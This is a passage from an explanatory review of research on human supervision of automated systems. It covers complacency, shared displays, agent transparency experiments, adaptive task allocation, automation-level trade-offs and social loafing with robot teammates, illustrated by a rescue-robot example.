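6. The computer flies the plane through the limits unless the pilot steps in.

Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed the problem, 12 noticed it too late to keep within the limits, and only two succeeded. These figures measure whether pilots detected and corrected a failure. They don't necessarily reflect complacency, because even a pilot who looks at the display regularly could fail to notice that something is no longer there. The figures also come from one cockpit design, so they don't show how much a clearer display would have helped.

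Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) observed people working with a remote robot over two years and concluded, in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, that different factors disrupt common ground at different levels of autonomy. In the building search, a rescuer who gives every driving command mainly needs to know what surrounds the robot. Once the robot plans its own route, the rescuer also needs to know why it skipped a room.

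### A shared map can mislead

A shared information space is a display, map, plan or record that all team members can read and change. It makes grounding easier because partners can point to things instead of describing them. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, 2004) discusses shared visual spaces, which let people see roughly the same objects at roughly the same time. Designers have to choose what such a space shows, the viewing angle, the level of detail and how often it refreshes. If the rescuer's map refreshes every 30 seconds, it may show the robot at the storeroom door after the robot has already left the storeroom.

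Klein and colleagues warn that people can also look at the same scene and wrongly believe they interpret it the same way. The difference in interpretation may be much larger between a person and a machine. Suppose the robot's route planner uses colored marks on the shared map but not typed notes. The rescuer types the caretaker's tip next to the storeroom, sees it appear, and assumes the robot will take it into account, but the tip has no effect on the robot's route.

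*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2022 analysis of military teams, describes grounding with machines as typically "one-sided and fixed". The person does almost all the work of establishing common ground, and the machine does not adapt to what the person knows, prefers and expects. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the machine presents information without checking for evidence of acceptance. For example, after the robot marks a dusty scan, it does the same thing next whether or not the rescuer has seen the mark.

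Klein and colleagues made a similar point in 2004, writing that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since made grounding less fixed, because they can ask follow-up questions and tailor an answer to the reader. But their fluency can also make them seem more reliable than they are.

### Mismatches or reassurance

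The argument that common ground reduces complacency depends on people noticing mismatches. A shared display shows what the machine has recorded and what it intends to do. If this conflicts with something a person knows, they check it and catch the error. On the rescuer's map, a green "empty" mark on the storeroom would appear next to the caretaker's tip, and a rescuer who saw both would probably want a second scan.

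But a good display may also reassure people. A map full of green rooms makes the robot look thorough, and if the robot gives a sensible reason for skipping one room, the rescuer may be less inclined to question its next decision. Reading the extra information also leaves the rescuer less time to look at camera pictures.

Either argument could explain a rise in stated trust, so it is more useful to look at what people do when the machine is wrong. If mismatches prompt people to check, those who see more of the machine's reasoning should reject more bad advice while still accepting good advice. If the display mainly reassures them, they should accept more advice, both good and bad. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes bad advice and gives people some way to recognize it.

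### Showing a machine's plans and reasons

Many relevant experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (noticing things, understanding them and anticipating what comes next) to the information a machine should provide. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains the model and reviews three research programs based on it.

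At level 1, the machine shows its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 adds its predictions, its chances of success and its uncertainty. The search robot might report that it is going to the kitchen (level 1), that it chose the kitchen because rubble blocks the corridor to the storeroom (level 2), and that it expects to arrive in two minutes but may get a poor scan because of dust (level 3).

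In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with students who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended plans and the student chose one. Every student used three displays, one showing level 1 alone, one showing levels 1 and 2, and one showing all three levels. The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent.

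With the fullest display, the students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. They took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload. Their stated trust also rose, but it is more important that they followed the agent more selectively. The mismatch argument predicts this selectivity, since the display let students compare the agent's reasoning with information the agent had left out.

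The conditions were favorable, however, because the agent was wrong so often that students had little chance to get used to a reliable machine, and reviewing its plans was their main job. The experiment was therefore more like the single-task version of the 1993 flight simulation than the version with competing tasks. Mercado and colleagues' result doesn't show that a transparent display would bring a busy operator's attention back to a machine that has worked well for months.

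In a replication, Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions and changed the display's layout. The students again made the best decisions when they saw everything, and workload again did not rise, but they took longer to respond. Tove Helldin and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2014 with an automated aid for classifying targets. Showing its sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved people's classifications and raised their trust, but slowed them down and increased their workload. There is therefore more evidence that the extra information improves decisions than that people can absorb it without slowing down or working harder.

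In another of the three programs, people watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next steps better when the display included its predictions. Adding information about uncertainty didn't improve their awareness further. They reported the most trust when the display showed all three levels without the uncertainty information, but the small drop when it was added was not significant. These measures don't show whether the display would have helped people catch a bad decision by the robot.

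### When more detail made things worse

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, measured complacent behavior more directly. Their participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle while watching for targets. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong, and participants accepted or rejected each one. The main measure of complacency was the number of wrong recommendations they accepted.

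Each participant received one of three types of message. The simplest only announced the recommended change. The second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the third also gave the age of the information behind that reason, such as one hour. In the first of two experiments, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. The table shows how the groups compared.

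| RoboLeader's message | Wrong recommendations accepted | Route choices | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only | More | Worse | Higher |
| Change and reason | Fewer | Better | Lower |
| Change, reason and age of information | More | Worse | Higher |

Giving a reason for the advice reduced complacent behavior without increasing reported workload. Adding the age of the information raised complacency back to roughly its level with no reason. The two groups that accepted more bad advice also reported more trust, so a designer who judged the messages by trust ratings would have chosen one of the worse ones.

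Too much transparency could explain this result, but so could the difficulty of interpreting a report's age. Fog reported an hour ago may have since cleared or thickened. Wright and colleagues attribute the return of complacency to this ambiguity. Their explanation is plausible, but no group received an equally detailed message with a clear meaning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ambiguity from the effect of having more to read.

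Accepting bad advice may also have been reasonable at times. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that operators who go along with an agent may recognize that they don't know enough to overrule it. In this experiment, no participant had information about the alternative route, but a commander sent messages about whether there was activity on the main route. A stated reason from the agent may have helped by giving participants something to compare with those messages.

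The second experiment fits this interpretation. Participants had information about both routes, and giving them RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacent behavior. They could already judge the routes, so they had less to gain from an explanation. Adding the age of the information again seemed to do harm, as participants performed worse and decided more quickly.

People differed more in this experiment. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were less prone to complacency performed better than the others when given reasons, but not when given only the recommended change. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the reasons seemed to hurt complacency-prone people more than they helped anyone else. The review suggests tailoring explanations to the individual, but that would be risky to do on this evidence because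 the questionnaire was the 1993 scale that did poorly in Merritt and colleagues' study.

### Showing confidence case by case

In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current assessment. Pilots with this display had fewer ice-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

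These results cover performance, reliance and trust calibration, and come from experienced pilots rather than students. An overall reliability figure doesn't show which piece of advice to doubt. Variable reliability kept people alert in the 1993 flight simulation, and a changing confidence display may also do this without making the machine any worse.

The display can help only as far as the machine's confidence is accurate. If dust spoils a scan, the robot's software can probably detect the poor data and lower its confidence. But if a person is lying behind thick insulation, the scan may be clean and the room may appear empty. Unless the software takes insulation into account, it will report high confidence. A rescuer who has learned to recheck only low-confidence rooms will then be less likely to look again, so the display could make the missed person harder to find.

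### Fluent answers

Language models make this problem harder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people confuse polished writing with reliability. A model can phrase an invented fact as confidently as a true one, and citations and a tidy structure can make its answer look like an expert's. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance by what people do, such as accepting a wrong answer.

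Clark and Brennan's theory helps explain why this happens. In conversation, a relevant reply is good evidence that the other person has understood. Language models give relevant replies even when they get the facts wrong, so a user can have strong evidence that the model understood but very little that its answer is accurate. Follow-up questions may strengthen the impression of understanding.

One possible remedy is to adapt the explanation to the system's confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 approach that explains only the top prediction when confidence is high and also explains the alternatives when it is low. This would draw attention to doubtful cases instead of only justifying the system's answer every time. But it needs reliable confidence estimates, which they say are harder to obtain for language models than for older predictive systems.

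Their paper makes an argument and proposes research but doesn't test whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Its new data come from 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database from 2015 to 2025, which three language models classified and one of the researchers validated. The number of incidents involving over-reliance rose as people used AI more widely. Such reports can't show how often users fail to check an answer, because people have to notice a problem before they can report it.

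### Information without an answer

The experiments on plans, reasons and confidence all gave people information only. None of these machines needed evidence that the person had understood its message before it went on. The students could reject a plan, but they couldn't tell the agent which constraint it had overlooked and get a revised plan back. The 2018 review recognizes this gap and calls for transparency in both directions, with controls that let people change the priorities a machine works from. At that time, its benefits were still untested in these programs. (A later section covers AI agents that make plans together with people.)

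Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008), in *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, came closer to full grounding. They gave people a software stand-in for a remote robot, which gave feedback on a user's proposed plan before the robot carried it out. This resembles Clark and Brennan's two phases, because the user learned how the system would interpret the plan while there was still time to change it.

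People who used the stand-in performed better and more efficiently on an exploration task and had a more accurate idea of what the robot could do. They also felt more effective and had a stronger sense of collaborating with the robot. Understanding a robot's abilities better should help people calibrate their trust, but these results don't show whether people would check the robot's work or catch an unexpected failure. Feeling more like a collaborator could also lead people to check less.

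People can exchange confirmations and still misunderstand each other. Klein and colleagues describe a speaker who asked his assistant to send his presentation to a colleague. She sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, because she didn't count them as part of the presentation. Klein and colleagues doubt that having people report back would generally prevent such mistakes, and think the speaker should have explained that he wanted the colleague to run the same session.

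The rescuer could do the same. If the rescuer only tells the robot to scan the storeroom, an "empty" result completes the order. If the rescuer also enters that two people may be inside, and the robot's software can use that information, the same result conflicts with the purpose of the scan, and the software could flag the room for a second look even if the rescuer is too busy to notice the mismatch.

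## Does keeping an active share of the work keep people alert?

People catch more of a machine's failures after doing its job themselves for a while, and they tend to recover better from a breakdown when they have kept part of the decision-making. Giving them some other job to keep them busy is riskier, because competing work drew people's attention away from the gauges in the 1993 flight simulation.

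### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether adaptive allocation, in which tasks pass between person and machine during the work, could fix the poor monitoring seen three years earlier. Participants again tracked a target and managed fuel while watching an automated system, which this time monitored the engines. The experiment ran for three half-hour sessions.

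The experimenters gave everyone in one group the engine task back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then automated it again. In another group, they gave it back only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

Every group detected few failures in the first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual work, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through a working shift. Still, it measured how many failures people caught, so it is more relevant to complacency than most of the evidence on teamwork.

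The group chosen for poor monitoring might have improved anyway, since people picked for a bad score often do better the next time, but that can't explain the improvement in the other group, where everybody took the task back. It is less certain why ten minutes of manual work helped. It may have reminded people what a failing engine looks like, broken up the monotony, or led them to think that the experimenters cared about the engines. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduced the benefit in a simulated network, which suggests that relearning could be enough. A group that spent the same ten minutes on an unrelated task would have helped to separate these explanations.

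Deciding when to hand a task back is harder outside the laboratory. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe four possible triggers: an event in the mission, a drop in the person's performance, a physiological signal, and a model's prediction of how the person is doing. They point out that an operator of a highly automated system may do so little that there is hardly any performance to measure. Experimenters can plant failures and count how many go unnoticed, but a machine reliable enough to make people complacent rarely fails. Physiological signals can cross a threshold every few seconds and keep switching the task back and forth. A fixed schedule avoids both problems, and it also improved monitoring in the 1996 study.

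The 1991 report also includes an experiment on frequent switching between manual and automated control. Twenty-four non-pilots completed four half-hour sessions of the flight simulation. In each session, they did everything by hand for ten minutes, had one function automated for ten, and then took it back. Automation improved performance on all three flight tasks, but the gain was statistically reliable only early on. Manual performance kept improving with practice while performance with automation did not, so the gap closed. People did no worse after taking the function back than before they gave it up, though ten minutes is too short to lose much skill.

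Parasuraman and colleagues also asked participants to count small deviations in the automated function. Participants reported about 40% of them, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that people kept supervising the automation. However, participants missed about 60%, although they knew they might have to report them.

Handing work back to people can slow the team down, and a simulation with a fixed length may not show the delay. Suppose the search robot scans a room every two minutes, and a rescuer operating the heat sensor by hand takes four. With ten manual minutes in each hour, the team scans two and a half fewer rooms. If one room in ten has somebody in it, the team reaches an average of 0.25 people later than it could have. In the other 50 minutes the robot reports about 25 rooms as empty, and if one in 100 of those reports is wrong, it misses 0.25 people. Even if the manual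 practice raised the rescuer's chance of catching such an error from 30% to 60%, the team would find only 0.075 more people per hour. Practice that slows the search this much makes sense in training, during a lull, or when the sensor is much less reliable.

### Controlling traffic and watching it

Air traffic control allows a cleaner comparison between doing a job and watching it, because either controllers or pilots can keep the same aircraft apart. In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman had controllers take both active and passive roles with simulated traffic. In the active role, controllers looked for aircraft on conflicting paths and gave instructions to separate them. In the passive role, they clicked a button to report a conflict and left the pilots to resolve it, as under Free Flight.

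According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of the study, the same controllers spotted conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when they were actively controlling traffic and 197 seconds ahead when they only watched. Watching delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic, with about 17 aircraft on the screen, but caused no delay in moderate traffic, with about 11.

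Active control made controllers faster but didn't significantly reduce the number of conflicts they missed. They missed 65% of conflicts in heavy traffic, compared with 15% in moderate traffic. The type of control didn't affect workload either, perhaps because the effort of resolving conflicts replaced some of the effort of monitoring.

Part of the time difference may come from how the controllers could respond. A controller who can move an aircraft has a reason to act early as a precaution, while one who can only click a button may wait to be sure. The controllers were also watching human pilots, so the experiment measures the effect of being out of the loop but doesn't measure trust in a machine.

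People may benefit from keeping only part of a task. Hancock and colleagues' *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control of a weapons task with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. People then responded faster on a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation, when the computer handled everything. Both levels of automation produced less tracking error than manual control. Keeping the final step seems to have kept people responsive while leaving them enough attention for their other tasks. However, response time on a monitoring task is only indirect evidence of whether they would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

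Recent driving research is consistent with the controllers' results on speed. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people using automated driving recognized hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. Those using automation also overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. Operators' own sense of alertness is therefore poor evidence that a design keeps them alert.

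### Taking over after a breakdown

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied out-of-the-loop problems by having people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control people kept and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do on their own. Those who kept more control lost less awareness, and people did best on both awareness and recovery at middle levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

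Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues collected 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning criticized for its reliance on students. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more within a stage of the task or took on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information. They then correlated that ranking with the ranking of people's results. A correlation of +1 means that results rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they fell with every step.

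| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the person has to take the task back | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus helped during normal operation but hurt when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The workload result just missed statistical significance, and the awareness result barely reached it.

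The drawbacks of automation seemed to grow most sharply when it went from gathering and analyzing information to recommending or choosing an action. In the search, this is the difference between a robot that marks doubtful rooms on the map and one that also picks the next room. Onnasch and colleagues looked separately at six experiments that crossed this boundary. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with ordinary performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They suggest that people who have to choose for themselves build up the understanding they later need to work alone.

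The −0.90 correlation seems to come from only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, because they are the only two whose individual results could produce it. The method also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so the correlations measure how consistently automation helped or hurt, not by how much. A small experiment that failed to detect a real harm would have counted as zero in the average.

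Some of the 18 experiments had contrary results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber with 30 people, awareness and workload both rose with more automation, and recovery from failures was almost unrelated to the level of automation. Onnasch and colleagues also found no support for the popular advice to choose a middle level. Each step up seemed to add some risk, so they recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery matters.

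### The dispute over real workplaces

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports in full the nuclear control-room experiment that challenged this pattern. Apart from the rise in situation awareness already mentioned, the experiment showed no effect of automation on workload or on how well licensed crews handled a failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant broke, while the automation that guided operators through procedures kept working throughout. Good automation might well help people deal with a broken valve, but the experiment gives little evidence of how they would cope if the automation itself gave them a wrong step or stopped working.

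They also objected to how the experimenters measured awareness. Operators rated how important various readings were, which someone who knows the plant could do without knowing the current readings. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on performance. Operators did report worse out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted this result because performance had not changed.

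The objection about the valve matters most for complacency, because Jamieson and Skraaning did not test whether crews would notice a fault in the automation itself. They showed that trained crews can use a lot of automation and still handle a fault in the equipment it serves. This matters in real plants, where equipment often breaks while the automation is sound. However, each crew faced a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, so by the second scenario the crew was probably looking for one. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far their model applies to real workplaces.

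Balfe and colleagues studied a more realistic control task in *Impact of Automation*. Workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption, and people's performance varied least at the highest level of automation. A middle level still provided much of the benefit, so it is an attractive choice if it also preserves people's ability to recover when the automation fails.

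A recent air traffic simulation suggests a limit to having automation supply information while people make the decisions. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined a simpler aid, which highlights aircraft that may be in conflict, alongside more advanced automation. The aid could help people when the advanced automation failed. When both failed, people detected fewer failures, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention. Similarly, a rescuer who uses a robot's map to choose every room is active but still depends on the map.

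### Long shifts with little to do

Most of these experiments kept people busy, but Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied people who had almost nothing to do. They supervised a group of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones, while an automated planner did most of the work. Observers watched video of the sessions and judged where people's attention was.

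Participants gave the system their full attention 34% of the time and were completely distracted 44% of the time. Their attention declined as the mission went on. Those who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking targets. Low workload did not always mean poor performance, and participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload.

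People also tended to drift toward a similar level of activity, well above what was necessary, however little the mission required. This extra activity was associated with better results in searching for and destroying targets, but it interfered with the planner's tracking. Active involvement can therefore make a team perform worse if the person keeps disturbing something the machine does well.

The top scorer concentrated hard and was distracted only about 10% of the time. The runner-up was distracted about 45% of the time but switched between the mission and other things in a regular cycle, and did almost as well.

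In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to teach all participants the runner-up's strategy with chimes that prompted them to switch their attention. Nine students each supervised four vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. They could read, eat, use laptops and talk to the others in the room. The required work took up 2.1% of their time, and they did about seven times that much work.

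The chimes made no significant difference to performance, and scores were slightly lower with them. These students were far more attentive than Hart's, distracted only 12% of the time, and some found it confusing to hear a prompt when they were already looking at the screen. The most distracted student did follow the rhythm of the chimes. He scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first, so his case is weak evidence that the chimes help.

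A questionnaire on proneness to boredom didn't predict who would do well. The best and worst performers had the same score. An employer selecting people for this work would probably learn more by watching them do it for a few hours. Neither study planted errors in the planner, so their results cover attention and team performance but not how well people detect failures.

People also differ in how much involvement suits them. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) gave the RoboLeader agent increasing control over a convoy's routes while people also watched for targets. Overall, more autonomy improved performance and reduced workload. People with poor spatial ability improved with each increase in autonomy, and their awareness rose almost to the level of those with good spatial ability. People with good spatial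 ability did worse at the highest level of autonomy. Only those who rated themselves good at controlling their attention benefited from more autonomy.

When the agent took over the routes, the people who were good at them may have lost a useful source of information, while the rest may have been relieved of a burden. Whether or not this is the explanation, a single fixed share of the work is unlikely to suit every operator.

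### The same task or a different one

Research on boredom suggests giving operators more to do, while research on complacency suggests giving them less. Both can be right if the kind of extra work matters more than the amount.

In the 1996 experiment, people took back the same task whose failures they later had to catch. In the air traffic experiment, the active controllers had more to do than the passive ones, but looking for conflicts and resolving them both required attention to the same aircraft. In the 1993 simulation, tracking and fuel management drew attention away from the task people had to monitor. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found a similar pattern. Drivers who took up tasks unrelated to driving had worse situation awareness with automation than when driving by hand.

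The meta-analysis gives this explanation less support because the number of competing tasks made no clear difference to its results. But only four of its 18 experiments used a single task, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

The table lists the expected effect of each kind of involvement on the rescuer. The first two rows have some experimental support, and the rest are predictions based on how attention seems to work.

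| What the rescuer does | Example | Failure it should help with | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes back the whole task for a time | Reads the heat sensor unaided for ten minutes | Missing bad scans later | Speed of the search |
| Keeps one step of the task | Chooses each room, using the robot's analysis | Slow recovery when the robot stops choosing well | Reliance on the analysis |
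| Does an unrelated task | Writes up the search log | Sleepiness and boredom | Checking the scans |
| Does a task that uses the machine's output | Steers by the robot's map | Map errors that get in the way | Checking output the task doesn't use |

Doing a step of the work helps keep people alert only if they have to think about it. A rescuer who must choose a room has to look at the map, while one who only approves the robot's choice can press the button without looking. A later section covers the same problem with approval requests from AI agents. The step also has to come early enough to expose the failure. In the allocated search, judging warm shapes comes too late for that.

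Returning a whole task to a person for ten minutes is still function allocation, and a designer could schedule this in a conventional system. The benefit in 1996 appeared after the person had handed the task back, when the work was divided as it had been before. With continuous interdependence, the person and the machine both contribute throughout.

Taking over the heat sensor shows the rescuer what can go wrong with a scan, which steering may never do, but steering with the robot gives constant feedback. The unmanned-vehicle studies suggest that sharing the work is not enough by itself to keep people alert. Their operators chose where to search and the planner worked out how, so each depended on the other. Hart's participants were still distracted for almost half the mission.

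An experiment could compare periodic manual work with continuous joint control. One group of rescuers would read the heat sensor by hand for ten minutes in every hour, a second would steer jointly with the robot throughout, and a third would only supervise. All three groups would then receive the same mistaken report that a storeroom was empty. If the first group caught the error most often, designers could get much of the alertness that advocates expect from interdependence by adding scheduled periods of manual work to an ordinary division of work.

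## Can being part of a team make people less careful?

It can, at least when two team members do the same job and nobody can tell who contributed what. Psychologists have often found that people put in less effort in human teams, and a 2023 experiment suggests that people also search less attentively when a robot has searched first. These findings are awkward for advocates of interdependence, who want people to work with machines as teammates. Their best reply is that people's work in these experiments was neither indispensable nor visible, and that a better-designed team would change both. Some evidence supports this reply, but most of it comes from human teams.

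### Why people ease off in company

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a group than when working alone. FORRT's teaching resource *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* traces the research to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who studied laborers working in groups. Loafing also affects mental work. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task similar to monitoring a machine.

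Diffusion of responsibility is the feeling that a job is less one's own because others share it. It may cause loafing, but people who feel fully responsible can also ease off because more effort seems pointless. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarizes a 1993 meta-analysis which found that people loaf more when nobody can judge their individual work, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well, and when their own contribution duplicates someone else's. All of these conditions except the task seeming unimportant apply to a rescuer who rechecks rooms for a robot that is nearly always right.

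Having company can also make people work harder. In a 2012 experiment, people did simple tasks better with a person or a robot present than alone. So treating a machine as a teammate could raise or lower effort, depending on the work.

Loafing is easy to confuse with complacency because both lead people to miss failures. The difference is that loafers check less than they would if the job were theirs alone. To show that people loaf with machines, an experimenter has to show that they check less because they share the job, and not just because the machine has a good record.

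### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested 44 students and analyzed the results of 42. Each student spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board the students searched and how long they took.

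One group worked alone. The other worked after Panda, an industrial robot arm, and saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. The experimenters had prepared the marks themselves, and the robot never inspected anything. But the students in this group had watched it hold a camera over a tray of boards, and they could hear it moving behind a partition while they worked. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

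Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups seemed to search equally hard. Both uncovered around 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. On the questionnaire, both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

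The evidence for a difference in detection is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches the test statistic only if the test was one-sided, which means it can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted drop in searching effort, which was supposed to explain the missed defects, did not appear.

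Still, a difference of this size would matter in a factory. Suppose the robot catches 94.8% of defects, as it seemed to in the experiment. It would then miss 52 of every 1,000 defects. An inspector as attentive as the students who worked alone would find 44 of these and miss eight, while one who searched like the robot's partners would find 34 and miss 18. The second check would still be well worth having, since the students who worked alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or 200 in 1,000. But a manager who estimated its value from how well people inspect alone would expect fewer than half the number of defects that actually escaped.

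### Looking but not seeing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They call this "looking but not seeing" and cite two earlier cases. In a 2012 experiment with an automated aid, people opened the information they needed to detect an error, missed the error anyway, and could not say what the information had been. In a 2007 study, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that it was wrong for the situation.

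If Cymek and colleagues are right, a record of where people look can make them seem more careful than they are. Studies of checking, including the Berlin experiments on diagnostic aids, often rely on such records. Cymek and colleagues propose measuring mental engagement through brain activity. A cheaper test would be to ask people now and then what they had just seen.

But the robot's partners may not have been loafing. They had searched 240 pictures without finding any defect that the robot had missed, while the students working alone had found defects regularly. People who search for something very rare may stop noticing it, with or without a teammate. The experiment needed another group that received the same marks from a program nobody described as a partner. If that group had missed as many defects, the cause would have been mainly the marks or the rarity of the errors rather than teamwork.

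A similar problem affects experiments on "algorithmic loafing", which *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* describes as mindlessly following a machine's recommendations. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) tested 239 people on criminal justice decisions and tried to induce loafing by repeatedly showing some of them correct advice. Those people did poorly when the machine was wrong, while people who saw only its explanations were better at overriding it. This result concerns reliance and is hard to tell apart from automation bias.

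In an earlier laboratory study, from 2020, Linda Onnasch and Theodoros Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls of given colors and numbers, alone and with either a human or a robot partner. People filled as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as they did alone. Those who worked with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. Their reports hint at loafing that didn't show in their performance, whereas the 2023 experiment found loafing in performance but not in what people reported. Neither study was a replication of the other, and the tasks differ too much to say which result is more typical.

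### A second person in the crew

A designer might add a second person to keep one person from trusting the automation too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They used the flight simulation from the 1999 experiment on automation bias, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties.

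Pairs did no better than individuals. Across all the conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If two people each miss 31% of events (1.85 out of 6) and watch independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the pairs should have missed far fewer events than individuals did. Loafing is one explanation, but the multiplication task could also have kept the co-pilots from watching, as competing tasks did in the 1993 experiment.

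The experimenters also tried three kinds of training. They told one group that they could verify the aid's directives, told a second that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for the first and 3.31 for the second. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference. Nothing reduced omission errors, perhaps because a wrong directive gives people something to check, but they get no cue when the aid misses an event.

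Mosier and colleagues reported in 2001 that crews in a study of 48 professional pilots still made both kinds of error, and that neither training nor prompts helped. The study, a NASA simulation, shows that trained crews are not immune to automation bias. But according to Skitka it had no solo group for comparison, so it is weak evidence about how much a second pilot contributes.

A later experiment in Berlin, by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey in 2022, found clearer signs of loafing. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second did fewer checks as time went on and missed more faults than people who worked alone. This is the closest human parallel to the circuit-board experiment, and this time the drop in effort was visible in how people checked.

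### Answering for the result

If people ease off because nobody will hold them responsible, making them answer for their work should help. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told people they would have to account for some part of their performance. People made fewer errors with the automation when they were accountable for overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were accountable for speed.

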